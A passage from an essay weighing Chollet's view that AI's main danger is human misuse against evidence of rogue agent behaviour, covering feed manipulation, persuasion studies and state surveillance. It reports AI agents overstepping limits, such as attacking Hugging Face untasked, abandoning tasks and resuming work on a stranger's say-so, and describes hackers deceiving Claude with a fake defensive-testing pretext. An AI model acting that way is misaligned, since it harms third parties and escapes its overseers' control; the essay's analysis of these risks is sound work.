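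That description fits the agent that stopped over a moral doubt and then continued when a stranger told it to. It fits less well with the agents that refused, since they had evidently questioned the plan. Mythos 5 is a harder case still, because it could give the right judgement when asked, but that judgement made no difference to what it did. If intelligence and goals are as separate as Chollet and Bostrom both think, a very capable system can, without contradiction, understand that an instruction is absurd and follow it anyway.

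Assigned tasks don't fully explain the agents' behavior either. A task can explain why an agent sought an answer, but nobody told it to target Hugging Face or a stranger's software project, and some of OpenAI's agents had abandoned their tasks altogether. If rogue AI means harm from an aim that nobody intended, the Hugging Face attack qualifies, and the AISI incident was at least an attempt at such harm. Neither shows a machine with a will of its own, so people who use "rogue" in that sense are right to say that nothing went rogue.

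Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report", from October 2026, agrees as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of their safeguards or alignment training. Chollet's reassurance in 2022 also rested on what AI could not yet do. The review calls Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

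## Misuse for surveillance, manipulation and power

Chollet's third premise is that the serious danger is what people do with AI. He developed it in 2018 and 2019, when the AI most people encountered every day was the software that picked posts for their social media feeds.

### How a feed could control its users

In "What Worries Me About AI", Chollet describes a loop in which a platform profiles its users from what they read, write and click. It controls what they see next, measures how they respond, and uses the response to choose better next time. Suppose the people running a platform want a woman to oppose a new railway. She ignores a post about the cost but comments angrily on one about a playground in the railway's path, so the platform shows her many more posts about playgrounds. *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs* reprints Chollet's conclusions, in which he warns that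 a sufficiently advanced algorithm could use such a loop to "effectively hijack our beliefs and behavior".

*Understanding Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Chollet's list of five weaknesses of the human mind that the system could exploit. Identity reinforcement means showing a view alongside things a person identifies with. For example, a keen angler might keep seeing posts by other anglers who oppose the railway. Negative social reinforcement means showing someone's post only to people who will attack it, and positive social reinforcement means showing it only to people, or bots, who will like it. Sampling bias means selecting friends' posts and news stories that support a view, so that it looks more popular than it is. Argument personalisation means choosing content that has already changed the minds of people with a similar psychological profile. Chollet thought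 AI might eventually write such content from scratch for each person.

That month he applied the argument to Facebook in a Twitter thread, which National Herald's *Google staffer’s Twitter appeal to not help Facebook’s scary AI research* reproduces. He wrote that a company that decides for years which news people see and who sees their posts effectively controls their political beliefs. He called the process "an RL loop", after reinforcement learning. In his view it would not need superintelligent AI, and mass control hadn't happened yet because "we're really bad at AI". He wrote that most of the industry still targeted ads with simple statistics and that only the biggest companies had switched to more advanced models. He asked AI researchers not to help Facebook.

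Chollet worked at Google at the time, and VentureBeat pointed out that Google also uses AI to choose what people see and competes with Facebook for AI talent. According to Nautilus, the journalist Glenn Greenwald made a similar objection, and Chollet called it "the laziest kind of thinking", arguing that Facebook's News Feed made the two companies different. His job is a reason to be wary of that distinction, but it doesn't affect the mechanism, which could work just as well on Google's YouTube.

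In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet said he also worried about mass surveillance, including facial recognition and the use of personal data to identify people and predict what they will do. He said China was pursuing it aggressively. When Fridman suggested that a recommendation algorithm could turn everybody into a Republican or everybody into a Democrat, Chollet agreed.

He also told Fridman that feeds were already doing damage without anyone intending to manipulate people. Companies had set their algorithms to maximise engagement, and fake news attracts more clicks than real news because writers can make it as outrageous as they like. This is hard to classify as misuse, because the companies got the engagement they wanted and the damage came from an objective that looked harmless. People who fear rogue AI worry about this kind of mistake. A feed that keeps acting, measuring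 and adjusting to raise a score is also pursuing a goal, even though it has no will of its own.

When Fridman then asked about long-term existential threats, Chollet declined to make long-term predictions. He said that nobody could yet see what dangers AI would pose in 50 or 100 years, but that feeds and biased algorithms were already causing harm. He was more cautious here than in his later remarks about Skynet.

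Chollet's remedy is to let users set the algorithm's objective. He said he would be uncomfortable with a company steering people's opinions even for good ends. A user might tell YouTube to maximise how much she learns about a subject, taking accuracy into account, and switch to another algorithm if she felt manipulated. Chollet said platforms would probably never offer such settings. Fridman pointed out that somebody still has to decide what counts as learning. He had learned a lot from a documentary about the flat Earth theory, but another viewer might not. Chollet thought this was mostly a problem of interface design. That seems too optimistic, because a platform can't measure learning directly. It would have to use a stand-in such as quiz scores or finished videos, and the algorithm would maximise that instead.

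### What the experiments found

Chollet argued that mass control had not happened because AI was too weak. AI has since improved enormously, and researchers have tested parts of his loop on real people.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether control over a feed can shape affective polarization. In the summer before the 2024 election, they recruited 1,256 American users of X and gave them a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. The extension changed nothing for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down in some people's feeds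 and inserted extra ones into other people's. Each group had its own control group.

People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this to about three years of change in American attitudes. About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. Chollet was therefore right that whoever controls the order of posts in a feed can change how people feel without their knowing it. But a shift of about two points is far from control, and given the margins of error, the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than four points. The extension also applied the same rule to everyone in a group and never learned from their reactions, so the experiment provides little evidence about feeds that do learn from them.

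X's algorithm does learn from its users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. That fits Chollet's point that influence builds up over years. But the algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported, or on how they felt about the opposing party. X may not have been trying to change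 anyone's politics, but the study is still poor evidence that a feed algorithm could make everybody a Republican.

Chatbots allow a closer test of personalised arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

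An average conversation moved people 9.4 points. Giving the model information about the person, which in some versions included age, gender and party, added only 0.43 points. Telling it to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Some psychological techniques, such as reframing an issue in terms of the person's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. So the profiling that most alarmed Chollet contributed little, and making many factual claims worked better than appealing to identity. The conversations could not test his two kinds of social reinforcement, because they included no friends or strangers to approve of or attack the person's views.

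The optimising step worked better than the profiling. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. With every method combined, the researchers estimate an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the chatbot's claims under those conditions were inaccurate.

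These are large effects for a short conversation, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. But the researchers paid people to take part, and they doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long, fact-heavy argument about politics with a machine.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports a 900-person study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than human opponents without it. The study can't show how much the personal information contributed, though it seems to suggest a larger effect, because the persuader changed too. Hackenburg and colleagues kept the persuader the same and used a far larger sample.

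### Surveillance and the people rulers need

Governments can find and frighten their critics instead of trying to change people's minds. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the chatbot to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to those reports, police teams used AI to monitor and profile critics of the government, translate material and write posts. The reports also say the teams harassed dissidents' families and once posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States.

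OpenAI matched some of these claims to posts online but couldn't verify others. The attempts at persuasion seem to have gone badly. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got over 300 shares or comments. According to the reports, intimidation was more successful, and some dissidents had become less active or given up.

ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, but the campaign apparently went ahead. The teams also used models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so the companies that made them can't control how they are used.

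The reports mention 300 operators in one province alone. Rulers have always needed such workers, as well as soldiers, clerks and engineers, and any of them can refuse orders, work slowly or tell a journalist. In August 1991, for example, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing work for which a small group would otherwise need other people's cooperation.

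Fewer staff also means fewer people who could leak. If each of 300 operators has an independent 2% chance of exposing an operation, the chance that it stays secret is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. With three operators, it is about 94%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because people who see a colleague punished for leaking may keep quiet, but having fewer operators still makes exposure less likely.

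AI helped a large staff in the Chinese case, but in Mali it came closer to replacing one. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a single consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Anthropic's Claude to create a surveillance system that collects mobile-phone data. A state that once needed a team of programmers to build such a system could now do it with one willing person.

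Chollet's claims that AI is a tool without goals and that the danger is misuse support each other here. A machine with no aims of its own has no conscience to make it refuse orders, so the more completely AI is a tool, the better it suits a dictator. Developers can train models to refuse, as OpenAI did, but a government can look for one that doesn't. Cheap AI can also spread power. Hackenburg and colleagues took a model small enough to run on a laptop and made it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Such a model would help a fringe movement as well as a government.

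### From misuse to rogue AI

The danger of misuse doesn't rule out a danger from rogue AI. To reach his full conclusion, Chollet also needs the separate claim that AI systems won't pursue harmful aims that nobody gave them, and the agent incidents of July 2026 are evidence against that claim.

A case from the previous year is harder to classify. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how hackers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, and the agent automated 80–90% of the work, from scouting the targets to preparing stolen data. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025)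 reports that they got into a small number of the organisations. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Claude also hindered them by making up some results, including passwords that didn't work.

This was misuse, since people chose the targets and the purpose and deceived the model into helping. Chollet's view easily explains their role. But the agent decided many of the steps itself, and OpenAI's agents used the same kind of ability when they attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Spies who leave most of the work to an agent may also lose track of what it does. If the agent had broken into the network of a hospital that nobody had chosen, in order to reach a target, the harm would have been both misuse and rogue behaviour.

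The remedies for misuse and for models acting on their own overlap only partly. Monitoring that detects an agent breaking into a network can catch it whether a person or the model chose the target. Training a model to follow its user's instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to act on its own, but also makes it more useful to a spy.

### Which danger should come first

A defender of Chollet can accept all this and still put misuse first, because lawmakers and regulators have limited time and staff and should begin with the harm that is more likely and easier to document. Misuse already has a long record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted over about eight months in seven areas, from fraud to biological misuse. CyberScoop reports that one was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

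The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and warn that drastic measures against it, such as restricting powerful models to a few organisations, would concentrate power. The 2026 essays by Techdirt and by Archer and Suhendra, which reject the word "rogue", partly share this view.

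The warning about concentrated power is serious, because a rule meant to prevent an AI takeover could make it easier for people to seize power. But priorities depend on the severity of a harm as well as its likelihood. If misuse were ten times more likely than a catastrophe caused by rogue AI, and the catastrophe were a hundred times worse, the catastrophe would have the greater expected harm. A defender of Chollet's view can fairly reply that nobody knows these numbers, and that a large enough imagined disaster would outweigh any more likely harm. Even so, regulators have to ask how much good one more inspector or rule would do, and it may do more against a neglected danger than against one that many people already work on.

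The known cases are also an uneven sample, because AI companies search their customers' accounts for misuse, while outsiders often learn what an agent did inside a company only if the company tells them.

Chollet prefers to regulate harmful applications, but this could miss harm that occurs before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only to products in use would not have covered them.
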